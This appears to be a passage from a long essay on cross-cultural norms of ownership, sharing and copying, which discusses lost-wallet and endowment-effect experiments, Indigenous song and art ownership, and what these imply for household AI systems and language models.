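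Overall, 40 percent of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51 percent when it did. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and the figure rose to 72 percent. They concluded that keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves. Employees in those three countries were also more likely to write when the wallet contained a key, which was useful only to the owner, so concern for the owner played a part too.

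In the lost-wallet experiment, the share of employees who emailed the owner ranged from about three quarters in Switzerland to about one in seven in China. An employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back was counted the same as one who took it, so these figures don't show that people in the two countries disagree about whether one may keep a lost wallet. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China, few employees sent an email, but the researchers got back more than three quarters of the wallets. A model trained only on the original figures could easily treat a difference in how people return things as a difference in honesty.

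### A cousin and a motorbike

Suppose a household assistant sees the owner's cousin wheel a motorbike out of the yard at nine in the evening. The cousin hasn't asked anyone that night, and he returns it at seven with less petrol. The table shows how the rules described above might apply, although nobody has tested most of them on motorbikes.

| Rules | When the cousin may have the bike | What he owes afterwards |
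|---|---|---|
| Kerekere | He asks and needs it; the owner could hardly refuse | Nothing definite, but the owner can ask him for something later |
| Hxaro | The two are partners and the owner gives it to him | A different gift, perhaps a year later; the bike need not come back |
| Osotua | The two are partners, and he asks because of a real need, such as a sick child | Nothing, not even the petrol |
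| English law | The owner consents, or the cousin believes he would have | The bike |

English law treats taking a vehicle without consent as a separate offence from theft, because theft requires an intent to deprive the owner permanently. A cousin who honestly believes the owner would have agreed commits neither offence. Under the other three systems he is normally supposed to ask, so English law is more lenient on this point.

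The cousin may have asked in a way the assistant didn't recognise. Noa Lavi and David Friesem, who edited the book containing Spikins's *Sharing and inclusion* (2019), recall a video of an Aboriginal woman grilling a fish. She told her two-year-old nephew to say that he didn't have a fish, instead of saying that he wanted one. When he did, she gave him some. If the cousin remarked at supper that his own bike had broken down, and the owner said nothing, both may have understood that he could borrow the owner's.

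The assistant would learn more by asking the owner than by guessing at the local custom, and there is usually time to ask, because an overnight ride is seldom an emergency. It could start by asking, "Did you know that your cousin has the bike?" If the owner didn't know, the assistant could ask whether the cousin normally has to ask first, and whether the owner would have said yes. It could then ask when the bike should be back and whether the cousin should fill the tank. It should ask about the cousin's need only if that would change the owner's answer.

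The assistant should also ask in private. An owner who is asked in front of his cousin may have to say he doesn't mind, and an assistant that stored this answer as permission would let the cousin take the bike again. Even in private, "He's family" could mean that the cousin is welcome to the bike or that the owner sees no way to stop him. The assistant can find out which by asking whether the owner would like help keeping the bike at home next time, for example by putting the key somewhere else.

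## Attachment to possessions and exposure to markets

Suppose the cousin crashes the borrowed motorbike and replaces it with another of the same make, age and mileage. Some owners would be satisfied, but others would feel they had lost something, even though the new bike would sell for just as much. A property model that advises on replacements needs an assumption about how common this sense of loss is.

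The *endowment effect* is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. If a household robot breaks a mug, the owner is likely to want more than the price of a new one where the effect is strong, but an equivalent mug or its price should usually be enough where it is weak. A strong effect also makes neighbours likely to refuse many of the swaps an assistant tries to arrange. Most of the experiments took place in North America and Western Europe, so a model trained on their results could easily treat the attachment they found as universal.

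### The exchange test

Researchers measure the endowment effect with either prices or swaps. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* describes a price experiment in which half the students in a class at Cornell University received a coffee mug and could sell it to a classmate. Few mugs sold, because their owners asked for more than the other students would pay.

In a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, one group received mugs and could swap them for chocolate bars, while another received chocolate bars and could swap them for mugs. About 90 percent of each group kept what they had. When other people chose between the two, about half took each.

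Without an endowment effect, half the participants should swap even if one good is much more popular. Let *q* be the share of people who prefer the mug. If the researchers give out the two goods at random and in equal numbers, the people who start with chocolate swap with probability *q* and those who start with a mug swap with probability 1 − *q*, so the overall rate is

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$$

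Suppose that a share *k* of people keep whatever they receive and everyone else chooses by taste. The trading rate then falls to (1 − *k*)/2. Knetsch's 10 percent would mean that about 80 percent of his participants would have kept whichever item they received.

The test counts refusals to swap but doesn't measure how strongly people prefer to keep their mug. Someone who likes both mugs equally may keep the first to avoid the effort of swapping. People who answer at random will also swap half the time, so a 50 percent swap rate doesn't prove that participants chose carefully.

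### Biscuits and lighters among the Hadza

In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) ran the exchange test with the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. A Hadza owns little beyond clothes, a knife and a bow and arrows, and if he has two knives, others will demand one.

Some Hadza live near the village of Mangola, northeast of Lake Eyasi, where tourists can reach them from the safari parks. In 1995, about one carload of tourists came each week during the high season, but by 2010, when the experiment took place, 10 to 20 came each week. Tour companies pay these Hadza for visits and hunts, and the men make extra bows and arrows to sell. Many buy food and alcohol in the village. Tourists seldom visit the west and southeast sides of the lake, because finding a camp there can take days of off-road driving.

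The sample was 91 adults from eight camps, 46 of them near Mangola and 45 in the remote areas. Each person made one decision about packets of biscuits that differed in flavour and another about plastic lighters that differed in colour. *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) gives the script. Apicella spoke to each person privately in Swahili on her last day in the camp, when she was handing out farewell gifts anyway. She told them that the item was a gift and asked whether they would like to keep it or exchange it for the other flavour or colour.

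In some camps she put the gift in the person's hands before asking. In others she left both goods on the ground and tossed a coin to decide which one the person owned. The table gives the share of decisions in which people swapped, calculated from the appendix's figures for each good.

| Procedure | Remote camps | Camps near Mangola |
|---|---|---|
| Apicella handed over the gift | 59% | 27% |
| A coin decided, and both goods stayed on the ground | 44% | 23% |
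| All decisions | 53% | 25% |

The remote Hadza swapped about as often as people with no endowment effect would. Those near Mangola swapped half as often, so by the formula above, about half of them were keepers. Apicella and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal. That seems right if the remote Hadza chose with any care, and they probably did, since they are often hungry and value both sweet food and an easy way to make fire. But they could have wanted the biscuits badly without minding which packet they got, especially since, according to the appendix, they probably couldn't read the labels and may not have known the fruit.

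### Did the experiment create the effect?

Economists had already objected in 2007 that the usual procedure could make people look attached to things when they weren't. Participants who receive a mug may think the experimenter chose it for them because it is the better item. They may also keep it because it is already in their hands and swapping takes effort. Earlier experiments had reduced the effect by making it obvious that the goods were assigned at random and by keeping them out of participants' hands.

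Apicella and colleagues used the coin toss to address this objection, and it does so fairly well. If the procedure alone had made the Hadza near Mangola reluctant, they should have swapped much more often when a coin decided and they held nothing, but they swapped slightly less often. People in the remote camps also swapped less often with the coin toss, mainly because they swapped only 31 percent of the lighters, compared with 62 percent under the other procedure. Only 16 people there made decisions about lighters after a coin toss, so chance may explain this.

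Under the stricter procedure, the difference between the two areas shrinks from 32 percentage points to 21 and is significant only at the 10 percent level. Exposure to tourists also varied by camp, not by individual, so the effective sample size for this comparison is closer to eight than to 91.

### What else differs around Mangola

The Hadza were not randomly assigned to live near tourists, and people who were already attached to their possessions might have moved to where they could buy more. But the remote camps seem to have had hardly any such people, so migration could explain the result only if nearly all of them had ended up near Mangola. Apicella and colleagues also used an earlier survey of Hadza friendships and family ties. Among people from the three camps near Mangola and two camps on the western shore, only 3.8 percent of ties crossed the lake. This is good evidence against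 much movement between those camps, but it doesn't cover the other remote camps.

Familiarity with the goods is a weaker explanation. Shops in Mangola sold neither the lighters nor these biscuits. Among the remote camps, distance from the village also made no visible difference to how often people swapped. If familiarity mattered, swapping should have been more common in the farthest camps, since fewer goods reach them.

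Some other difference between the two areas could explain these results equally well. The paper's regressions control for distance and the type of good, but not for schooling, which may differ between the areas. Manners might differ too. People who deal with foreign visitors almost daily may have learned that it is rude to hand back a gift. Since the script begins by calling the biscuits a gift, they might keep them out of politeness rather than attachment. The experiment did not test this explanation.

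Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets cause the effect. The Hadza near Mangola bought and sold more, but they also worked for pay, saw new goods and watched how Westerners behave with one another, and any of these could have mattered. The comparison does rule out many differences that would confound a study of Hadza and Canadians, for example, because the two Hadza groups share a language, ancestry and most customs.

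### Mugs and chocolates in North America and East Asia

Apicella and colleagues cite a 2010 finding that students of East Asian descent show a smaller endowment effect than students of European descent. The psychologists who ran the 2010 study randomly made some students owners of an object and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. They asked the other students for the highest price they would pay. In the first experiment, 116 students at Northwestern University in the United States priced a university mug. In the second, 105 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada priced a box of chocolates.

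| Students | Buyers would pay | Sellers wanted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American (mug) | $1.78 | $5.02 | $3.24 |
| Asian and Asian American (mug) | $3.08 | $4.68 | $1.60 |
| European Canadian (chocolates) | C$2.91 | C$5.89 | C$2.98 |
| Asian and Asian Canadian (chocolates) | C$3.21 | C$4.87 | C$1.66 |

In both experiments, the gap between buying and selling prices was about half as large among the Asian students as among the European American students. But in the mug experiment this was mostly because the Asian buyers offered $1.30 more. The Asian sellers wanted only 34 cents less than the European American sellers, so a robot that had to compensate owners for a broken mug would have owed both groups nearly the same. With the chocolates, most of the difference came from the sellers. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how owners feel about parting with things, unless one also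 looks at which price differed between the groups.

The psychologists' explanation was that people who think highly of themselves also think highly of whatever they associate with themselves, and that Western cultures encourage this more than East Asian ones do. They tested it on 97 students at Yunnan Normal University in China. Some first wrote a short essay about what made them stand out from others, and some wrote about their friendships. After the first essay, sellers wanted 16.6 yuan more for a mug than buyers would pay. After the second, the gap was 5.1 yuan and not statistically significant. Among students who wrote no essay, it was 8.1 yuan. The gap at this one university was about three times as large after one short essay as after the other, so a single level of attachment for "China" would be quite an unstable value for a model to store.

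In the last experiment, Canadian and Japanese students wrote about either how much or how little a Starbucks mug meant to them. After writing that it meant a lot, Canadian sellers wanted C$3.16 more than buyers would pay, whereas Japanese sellers wanted C$1.15 less, though that reversal could be due to chance. After writing that it meant little, the two nationalities did not differ reliably. The 133 students were split into eight groups of about 17, so the price estimates are imprecise.

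In a later study, *The relationship between endowment and ownership effects in memory across cultures*, Collard, Walford and colleagues (2020) used a different method and found a similar pattern. British participants showed the usual endowment effect, but Japanese participants did not. British participants with a stronger endowment effect also had a larger memory advantage for things they had connected with themselves. The Japanese participants showed no such link.

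*Ownership Polarization*, a dissertation, offers an alternative to the explanation from self-regard. It reports that the endowment effect reverses for objects with mainly bad qualities, and proposes that ownership matters because people relate what they own to themselves, whether or not this makes them value it more. If that is right, a robot that adds a fixed premium when it compensates owners for things it breaks would overpay for a wobbly chair that the owner had come to hate.

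### Do markets make people more attached?

The Japanese results suggest that *market integration*, the degree to which people live by buying and selling, is not enough to produce attachment to possessions. Japanese students buy almost everything they use, yet they show less attachment than British students. Experience of trading can even reduce attachment. John List found in 2003 that experienced sports card dealers did not show it, which suggests that people can unlearn it.

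Contact with markets could still have changed the Hadza in at least two ways. Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, argue that what looks like attachment is reluctance to trade on bad terms. A student who would pay only $3 for a mug may refuse to sell one for $4 because she knows that the shop charges $6. People can reason like this only if they know some prices, so Apicella and colleagues count the remote Hadza as partial support for the theory. But the theory does not easily explain the behavior of the Hadza near Mangola. They were swapping one packet of biscuits for another that cost the same, so there were no bad terms to avoid.

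Alternatively, attachment may be old and common, and life in a remote camp may suppress it. American children show the effect, as do capuchin monkeys in some experiments, though results for other primates are mixed. People may have little reason to grow fond of a spare knife if others will soon demand it. Apicella and colleagues mention suppression by forager culture as one way to reconcile their results with the animal studies, but they could not test it. On this account, visitors and shops would have weakened the sharing that suppressed attachment among the Hadza, rather than teaching them to be attached.

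Researchers have measured market integration more directly in studies of generosity. Starting in the late 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, often about a day's wage, and both get nothing if the other player rejects it. They ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets. In a later round, they also used the *dictator game*, in which the second player has no say, and measured the share of each household's calories that came from bought food. In both rounds, people in societies with more market integration tended to offer more.

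In Tanzania, people with more contact with markets are more likely to keep their own lighter than swap it, and across many societies, such people tend to give more money to an anonymous partner. These findings don't conflict, because a person can refuse a swap and still be generous, but they count against the idea that markets simply make people possessive. The game studies measure market integration on a proper scale but compare societies that differ in religion, community size and much else. The Hadza study compares people with the same background but records only which side of a boundary they live on. A study could combine these strengths by measuring how much food each Hadza household buys and repeating the exchange test as roads and tourists reach the remote camps.

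The games also show that a single measure can badly misrepresent how much a society shares. The Hadza made some of the lower offers, although they share most of their food in camp. An anonymous game lacks much of what makes people share in a camp, because nobody can ask for a share or watch a player keep the money.

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) used ChatGPT 3.5 to simulate members of six small-scale societies playing these games. The researchers gave it a profile of each society, compiled from web pages written mostly by outsiders. They knew of no field test of the endowment effect in any of the six except the Hadza. In a demonstration, the simulated Aché refused to swap a guava for palm pith. A person with no endowment effect would refuse about half of all such offers, so one refusal would be very weak evidence of the effect even if it came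 from a real Aché.

### Reluctance to swap and the right to refuse

In each of these experiments, the researchers established who owned the item before they measured anything. Apicella told each Hadza participant that the biscuits were theirs and then asked whether they wanted to exchange them. The remote Hadza's willingness to swap shows that they did not value a packet more because they owned it, but it does not show that anyone else was free to take it. A man may be willing to trade his red lighter for a blue one and still be angry if a neighbour swaps them without asking.

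The owner of a worn coat can also be deeply attached to it and yet live where she can hardly refuse a cousin who asks for it. Her attachment makes the loss more painful, but it doesn't give her a right to say no. Differences in the endowment effect are therefore only indirect evidence for premise 1, which concerns what owners may do and what they owe. They matter when a machine has to estimate how much a loss hurts somebody.

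A language model's own choices are a bad guide even for that estimate. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversed endowment effect, in which language models set lower prices as sellers than as buyers. Most of its preference tests used a small reasoning model, Qwen3, so larger models may behave differently. A model can also describe the human effect correctly without showing it. But an assistant that sold its user's old guitar at the price it would choose for itself might accept less than the user would.

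A robot still needs to ask, even when owners have little attachment to their possessions. If a robot in the remote camps had exchanged everyone's biscuits or lighter for the alternative without asking, 47 percent of the exchanges would have gone against the owner's choice.

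## Copying, authorship and the ownership of ideas

Someone who copies a song leaves the singer still able to sing it, whereas a robot that swaps a person's red lighter for a blue one leaves the owner without the red one. People who object to copying must therefore object to something other than losing the thing copied, and their objections vary from place to place.

### Three wrongs of copying

"Copying" can refer to at least three wrongs. A copier takes credit if he lets people believe he made what someone else made. He takes income if he sells, or gives away, what the maker could have charged for. He can also use knowledge he is not entitled to use, for example because it belongs to a clan he is not a member of.

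The remedies differ too. Naming the maker usually puts right a theft of credit, and payment can make up for lost income. Neither helps if the copier had no right to use the work. A stranger who performs a clan's sacred song needs permission beforehand from someone with the authority to give it, even if he names the clan and sends it the proceeds.

A society can care much about one of these wrongs and little about another. Among Kazakhs in China, according to research that Espinoza reviews, anyone may enjoy and use a folk song, but people attribute it to a particular singer or poet. The Kuikuro of Brazil allow people to pass on ritual songs only by voice and only for payment, and nobody may sell a recording. Some Yoruba families in Nigeria keep the recital of *oriki*, or praise poetry, to themselves. An assistant that always named its sources would satisfy the Kazakhs but not the Kuikuro or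 these Yoruba families.

### Children and copycats

Psychologists have mostly studied credit, and mostly with children. Fan Yang, Alex Shaw, Eric Garduno and Kristina Olson compared children aged three to six in the United States, Mexico and China, chosen because their laws protect ideas to different degrees. An index of intellectual property protection ranked the United States second, Mexico 55th and China 70th out of 115 countries in 2009, according to Yale Daily News' *Plagiarism attitudes common across cultures* (2014).

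The University of Washington describes the experiment in *No one likes a copycat, no matter where you live* (2014). Each child watched three 30-second videos in their own language. In each video, one puppet peeked at another's drawing, then drew an identical picture, a picture on the same theme with different colours and shapes, or something completely different. After each video, the child rated how good or bad the puppets were.

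The five- and six-year-olds in all three countries gave the copier a negative rating. Among the three- and four-year-olds, Mexican children preferred puppets that drew something original, while American and Chinese children made little distinction between originals and copies. The Chinese preschoolers also rated the exact copier above the puppet that drew something similar. Shaw suggested that China's emphasis on conformity might explain this. Small children who spend much of the day copying letters or characters may also have simply been rewarding an accurate copy. Olson points out that adults sometimes tell children to copy and sometimes to think of something new.

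Yang, who comes from China, had expected Chinese children to tolerate copying because schools there stress learning established principles, but by the age of five they did not. This is good evidence that disliking copycats doesn't depend on growing up under strong intellectual property law. *Who Is the Rightful Owner* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier research as showing that American and Chinese five-year-olds reject plagiarism because ideas belong to whoever has them first, but children's ratings of a puppet as bad don't show why they disliked it.

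Two other experiments help explain why people object to copying. In *No fair, copycat!*, Olson and Shaw found that children of seven, nine and eleven, and adults, disliked a plagiarist more than someone who drew the identical picture by chance, so the duplicate itself was not what bothered them. In *Whose idea is it anyway* (2014), children aged six to nine accepted the retelling of another person's story if the teller credited the source, so they were apparently objecting to the theft of credit. But no copier in the puppet videos named his source, so we can't tell from them whether children in Mexico and China would forgive one who did.

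### A song on an old cassette

Espinoza, Kristopher Smith and Barrett put similar questions to about 2,500 adults in twelve samples from eight countries (ten, according to the abstract). The study is in the same dissertation as the Achuar study of game and land, but in a different chapter. Each participant read three stories. In one, a musician buys a collection of old cassettes at a second-hand market and finds a very good song on one of them. In the others, a doctor finds a recipe for a wound medicine in an old book, and an artist finds a geometric drawing of a bird.

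The researchers varied where the song, recipe or drawing came from. In one version it was the work of a skilled but unknown person, in another it was traditional, and in a third the man made it himself. The traditional drawing showed a bird that was a sacred symbol of a local Indigenous group. Participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the man owned the idea, such as the song, and that he owned the object, such as the tape. The table gives the average ratings.

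| Sample | Idea: he made it | Idea: unknown author | Idea: traditional | Object: he made the idea | Object: unknown author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Japan | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| South Africa, Afrikaans | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| China | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Morocco | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| South Korea | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
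| South Africa, Zulu | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| South Africa, Sepedi | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Peru, Spanish | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Peru, Shipibo | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Ecuador, Spanish | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Ecuador, Shiwiar | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

These ratings are always about the man in the story. When he found the song on a tape, a low rating means only that the respondent thinks he doesn't own it. Respondents would answer 1 whether they thought the unknown songwriter still owned the song or that nobody did.

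Americans, Japanese, Afrikaans speakers and Chinese all gave the finder much less ownership of an idea than they gave a creator. Espinoza groups these four together, but the Moroccans' rating fell by 1.7 points, nearly as much as the Chinese rating (1.8). The difference is in how Moroccans judged the object. To measure how far people treat ideas differently from objects, one can take the drop for the idea and subtract the drop for the object:

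$$D=(I_{\text{made}}-I_{\text{found}})-(O_{\text{made}}-O_{\text{found}})$$

When the author is unknown, *D* is 2.8 − 0.4 = 2.4 for the Americans and 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 for the Chinese, but only 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5 for the Moroccans. Many Moroccans evidently doubted that the man owned even the tape or book he had bought. They may have suspected that goods at such a market were stolen, but nobody asked them about this.

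The Shiwiar, who speak a language related to Achuar, gave the finder more ownership of the idea than they gave the creator. Espinoza connects their answers to songs, which individuals and families among these peoples own and can sell. If people buy songs, buying the tape may look like buying the song on it. This would explain the high rating for the finder but not the lower one for the man who composed the song. The estimate of the difference is also imprecise because only 56 Shiwiar took part. It is 0.51 points when the author is unknown, with a 90 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.95, and the interval for traditional ideas includes zero.

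Espinoza notes that the countries with the most patents drew the sharpest line between creators and finders, and says he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. It doesn't fit South Korea well, which has a great many patents but whose ratings fell by only 0.6 points for an unknown author and 1.1 for a traditional idea. The three South African samples are stronger evidence against a legal explanation. All three groups live under the same copyright and patent law, but the Afrikaans speakers' rating fell by 2.0 points for an unknown author, compared with about half a point among speakers of Zulu and Sepedi. The Afrikaans speakers were also older, with a median age of 47 against 31, so age may account for some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a conditioned model given only the user's country would misjudge some users in South Africa.

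One sample looks wrong. Spanish speakers in Peru rated a man's ownership of an idea lower when he had thought of it himself (2.9) than when it was a traditional idea he had found in a market (3.7). They may really think this, but a mistake in translation or in coding the answers seems at least as likely.

Participants also rated what the man should be allowed to do with the idea, which helps to separate income from other concerns. Across all samples, the right to collect money from other users averaged 3.7 for a creator and 2.5 for someone who had found an unknown author's idea. The right to keep the idea to himself fell less, from 3.8 to 3.3, so people seem to have objected more to the finder profiting from the idea than to him keeping it to himself. When the author was unknown, Americans rated a finder's rights to make money 1.17 points below his other rights, while the Shiwiar rated them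 0.74 points above.

The results are less clear about the other two wrongs. Participants said whether the man should count as the creator, which would have measured credit, but the chapter's analyses leave these answers out. The averages also combine the sacred bird with the folk remedy and the old song, so they can't show whether anyone thought an outsider lacked the standing to use a sacred symbol.

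### Does Confucian tradition approve of copying?

Yang's expectation about Chinese children is common. *Cultural constructions of plagiarism in student writing* (2014), a study from Taiwan, suggests that plagiarism there might be a by-product of a Confucian education that emphasises memorisation and repetition. A language model trained on many such claims could easily tell a teacher that her Chinese students see nothing wrong with copying.

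People who make this claim often cite *To Steal a Book Is an Elegant Offense* (1995), by the Harvard legal scholar William Alford, but his argument is narrower. Alford holds that imperial China never developed a lasting equivalent of intellectual property law. The state restricted who could print certain works, but mainly to control what people read. Scholars and painters learned by reproducing the past, so they had little reason to demand exclusive rights over their work. Alford also blames foreign governments, which pressed China to adopt their laws without thinking much about whether they would work there. His title alludes to a Lu Xun story in which a failed scholar takes physical books and insists that this isn't really stealing, while the other customers in a tavern laugh at him.

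The Chinese legal scholar Zheng Chengsi disputed Alford's history. Some Song dynasty printers put notices in their books forbidding others to reprint them, and Zheng regarded these notices as an early form of copyright. Alford sees them as part of the state's control over publishing. Other critics reject the cultural explanation and think countries tend to copy foreign works until they have enough of their own to protect. The United States, for example, gave most foreign authors no copyright until 1891.

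Chinese scholars often worked passages from Confucian texts into their own writing without naming the source, but they may not have been taking credit for the words. Espinoza cites research suggesting that they saw no need to name the source. Educated readers knew these texts by heart. Similarly, a headline writer who borrows "to be or not to be" isn't claiming to have written the line. People can therefore encourage quoting well-known texts without attribution and still condemn a student who hands in a classmate's essay.

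The recent data also count against the popular claim that Chinese people regard songs and designs as common property. If they did, they should have denied ownership to the creator as well as the finder, but they rated the creator's ownership at 3.8 and the finder's at 2.0. The three East Asian samples, all from countries with a Confucian tradition, do not resemble one another very closely. The Japanese answered much like the Americans, the Chinese rated creators' ownership lower, and the South Koreans distinguished less between creators and finders than either. Chinese five- and six-year-olds disliked copycats, as American and Mexican children did.

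These findings don't refute Alford, who was writing about the history of law. The median age of the Chinese adults was 24, so most of them grew up after China's copyright law took effect in 1991, and people of their grandparents' generation might have answered differently.

### A painting of a waterhole

In the cassette stories, a traditional idea has no living owner who could object to its use, but in a well-known Australian case, an owner did object. John Bulun Bulun, an artist of the Ganalbingu people of Arnhem Land, painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole that is one of his people's most important sacred sites. R & T Textiles then imported and sold fabric that reproduced the painting without his permission. He sued, and the company admitted infringing his copyright.

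That dealt with the artist's claim, but George Milpurrurru, another Ganalbingu artist, had also joined the case on behalf of the Ganalbingu people. He argued that the painting drew on ritual knowledge that belonged to all of them, so they were the true owners of the copyright, regardless of the statute's rules on authorship. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), Justice von Doussa of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument because Australian law gives copyright to the author of a work, and this painting had one author. He also found no evidence that Bulun Bulun held the copyright in trust for the group.

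He did find that the artist owed his people a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. The Ganalbingu had allowed Bulun Bulun to use their ritual knowledge, so he had to avoid exploiting the painting in ways that broke their law and take reasonable steps to stop outsiders who did so. Bulun Bulun had already sued the company, so the group needed no further remedy. If he had refused to sue, the Ganalbingu might have been able to go to court themselves.

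This gives the group some protection against people with no standing, but only through the artist. Copyright eventually expires, while the Ganalbingu claim to the waterhole's imagery does not. The duty also arose because Bulun Bulun was an insider already bound by Ganalbingu law. An outsider who made his own picture of the waterhole, without copying anyone's painting, would not owe the group that duty or infringe copyright.

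A property model that stored a single author for each work would correctly identify Bulun Bulun as the copyright owner. It might then treat his permission as enough for any use of the painting, but under Ganalbingu law, and to some extent under Australian law since 1998, he can't give that permission alone.

### Songs for hunting and gardening

Among the Achuar, a valuable song usually belongs to a person or family. Espinoza describes *anent*, magical songs that people sing quietly or in their heads to attract game, make gardens grow or influence other people. A father typically teaches his to a son, and a mother hers to a daughter. The learner drinks tobacco water while the owner repeats the song until the learner knows it. Owners can also sell their songs. Don, the founder of San Lorenzo (both names are pseudonyms), once sold a hunting song for a shotgun and another for a boat engine. The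 first buyer hunted well afterward. The second did not, and Don thinks this is because he didn't take the time to learn the song properly.

Economists usually say that ideas differ from land or tools because any number of people can use an idea at once. Don describes *anent* differently. He explained that if everyone knows a hunter's song, the animals stop coming. On this belief, publishing the song uses it up, even if the publisher credits the hunter and earns nothing.

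The belief is weakening, or at least people in San Lorenzo disagree about it. An outsider who came to the village with an Achuar man named González recorded songs and myths from an old woman named Maria, who had earlier declined to let Espinoza record her. Her son Yakobo was angry when he found out. He assumed that the recordings would go online to attract tourists, and he wanted payment for his mother or the community. The dissertation includes a picture of the outsider's YouTube channel, but this doesn't establish that Maria's songs are on it. Maria died in the first Covid-19 outbreak in 2020, and her family has no copy of the recordings.

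Yakobo's complaint was mainly about income. He didn't mind outsiders hearing the songs, because he thought they wouldn't work for anyone without the right training and intentions. Publicity might even bring visitors and money to the village. Don had described secrecy as essential, but he also said that Achuar people could put their songs on the internet if they wished.

Adrian, the village president, was more concerned with González's standing, and told Espinoza that González had no right to collect the songs and stories. González was Achuar by birth and had helped found one of the region's Indigenous organisations, but he had tried to work with oil companies and no longer had land or a community. Adrian said people could choose to tell him their stories, but they shouldn't. González had bristled when Espinoza asked whether he could let an outsider record the songs and stories his father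 had taught him, and replied that the knowledge was his to share.

If someone asked an assistant to transcribe and publish Maria's recording, adding her name would therefore not address any of these complaints. Paying her family might satisfy Yakobo, but Adrian would still want to know who had collected the songs. Even proof that Maria sang willingly wouldn't settle the matter, because Yakobo did not claim that anyone had forced her.

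### A treaty about patents and a licence for data

Governments have tried to address part of this problem through patent law. On 24 May 2024, member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It was the first treaty from the responsible committee in 24 years, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026). Suppose a company applies for a patent on a wound medicine based on what a forest people know about three plants. As IISD explains, the company would have to disclose the plants' country of origin or source and which Indigenous people or local community provided the knowledge.

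The treaty is not yet in force. WIPO says it will take effect three months after 15 ratifications or accessions. Peru deposited its ratification on 8 July 2026, which the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Peru Ratifies WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge* (2026) calls another step towards entry into force. WIPO's notice about Peru (2026) was only the fourth in its series on the treaty, so the total is probably still well short of 15. WIPO's list of signatories (2026) includes Ecuador, but a signature alone doesn't count towards the 15.

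Even if it were in force, the treaty would mostly be a rule about credit. Patent applicants would have to say where knowledge came from, which may help a community claim a share of the profits under other laws, but the treaty itself would not require them to pay the community or ask its permission. It covers only patents, so it would not apply to Maria's songs or the Ganalbingu waterhole.

Some Indigenous organisations have turned to licences instead. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public to record themselves reading Māori sentences aloud. It collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to train speech recognition software. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the data rather than the owner, and releases data under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants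 to use the recordings has to ask, and the use has to benefit the people they came from.

This comes closer to protecting standing than copyright or the WIPO treaty, because the guardian can refuse even an applicant who would credit everyone and pay well. Supporters of open data might object that such restrictions slow research on languages that already get too little research. Te Hiku answers that most Māori speakers lack the means to build products from open data, so foreign companies would build them and sell them back to Māori speakers.

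A licence binds only people who get the data from the licensor. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio gathered from the internet. Te Hiku objected publicly, but its licence did not cover recordings that others had put online. A garden song on YouTube would be just as unprotected. A program that collects audio cannot detect from the sound that the singer's family expects payment or that the song was never meant for strangers.

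A licence like Te Hiku's also needs a guardian whom the singers accept. Many Māori speakers were willing to give their voices to a broadcaster they knew. In San Lorenzo, Don would leave the decision to each singer, Yakobo wants the family or the community paid, and Adrian thinks some Achuar should not be collecting songs at all. Before anyone there could license the songs to a company, the villagers would have to agree on who could sign.

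## What language models know about everyday norms in different societies

Researchers have rarely tested language models on norms as specific as who may license a garden song. They have more often tested ordinary manners, such as whether people may argue at a party or whether a guest should finish the food on his plate. These tests are a fair first check on premises 2 and 3, because a model learns manners and property norms from the same text and the same kinds of annotators.

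### Where machine norms came from

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from 2020, was one of the first large collections of norms for machines, and it was almost entirely American. Crowd workers in the United States read short descriptions of situations, many from Reddit forums and the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and wrote rules of thumb, each with a judgment and an action. "It is rude to drink a flatmate's milk without asking" would be a rule in this form. Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, learned partly from these rules. Visitors typed in a situation and got back a verdict such as "it's rude". *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) notes that such collections concentrated on Western norms.

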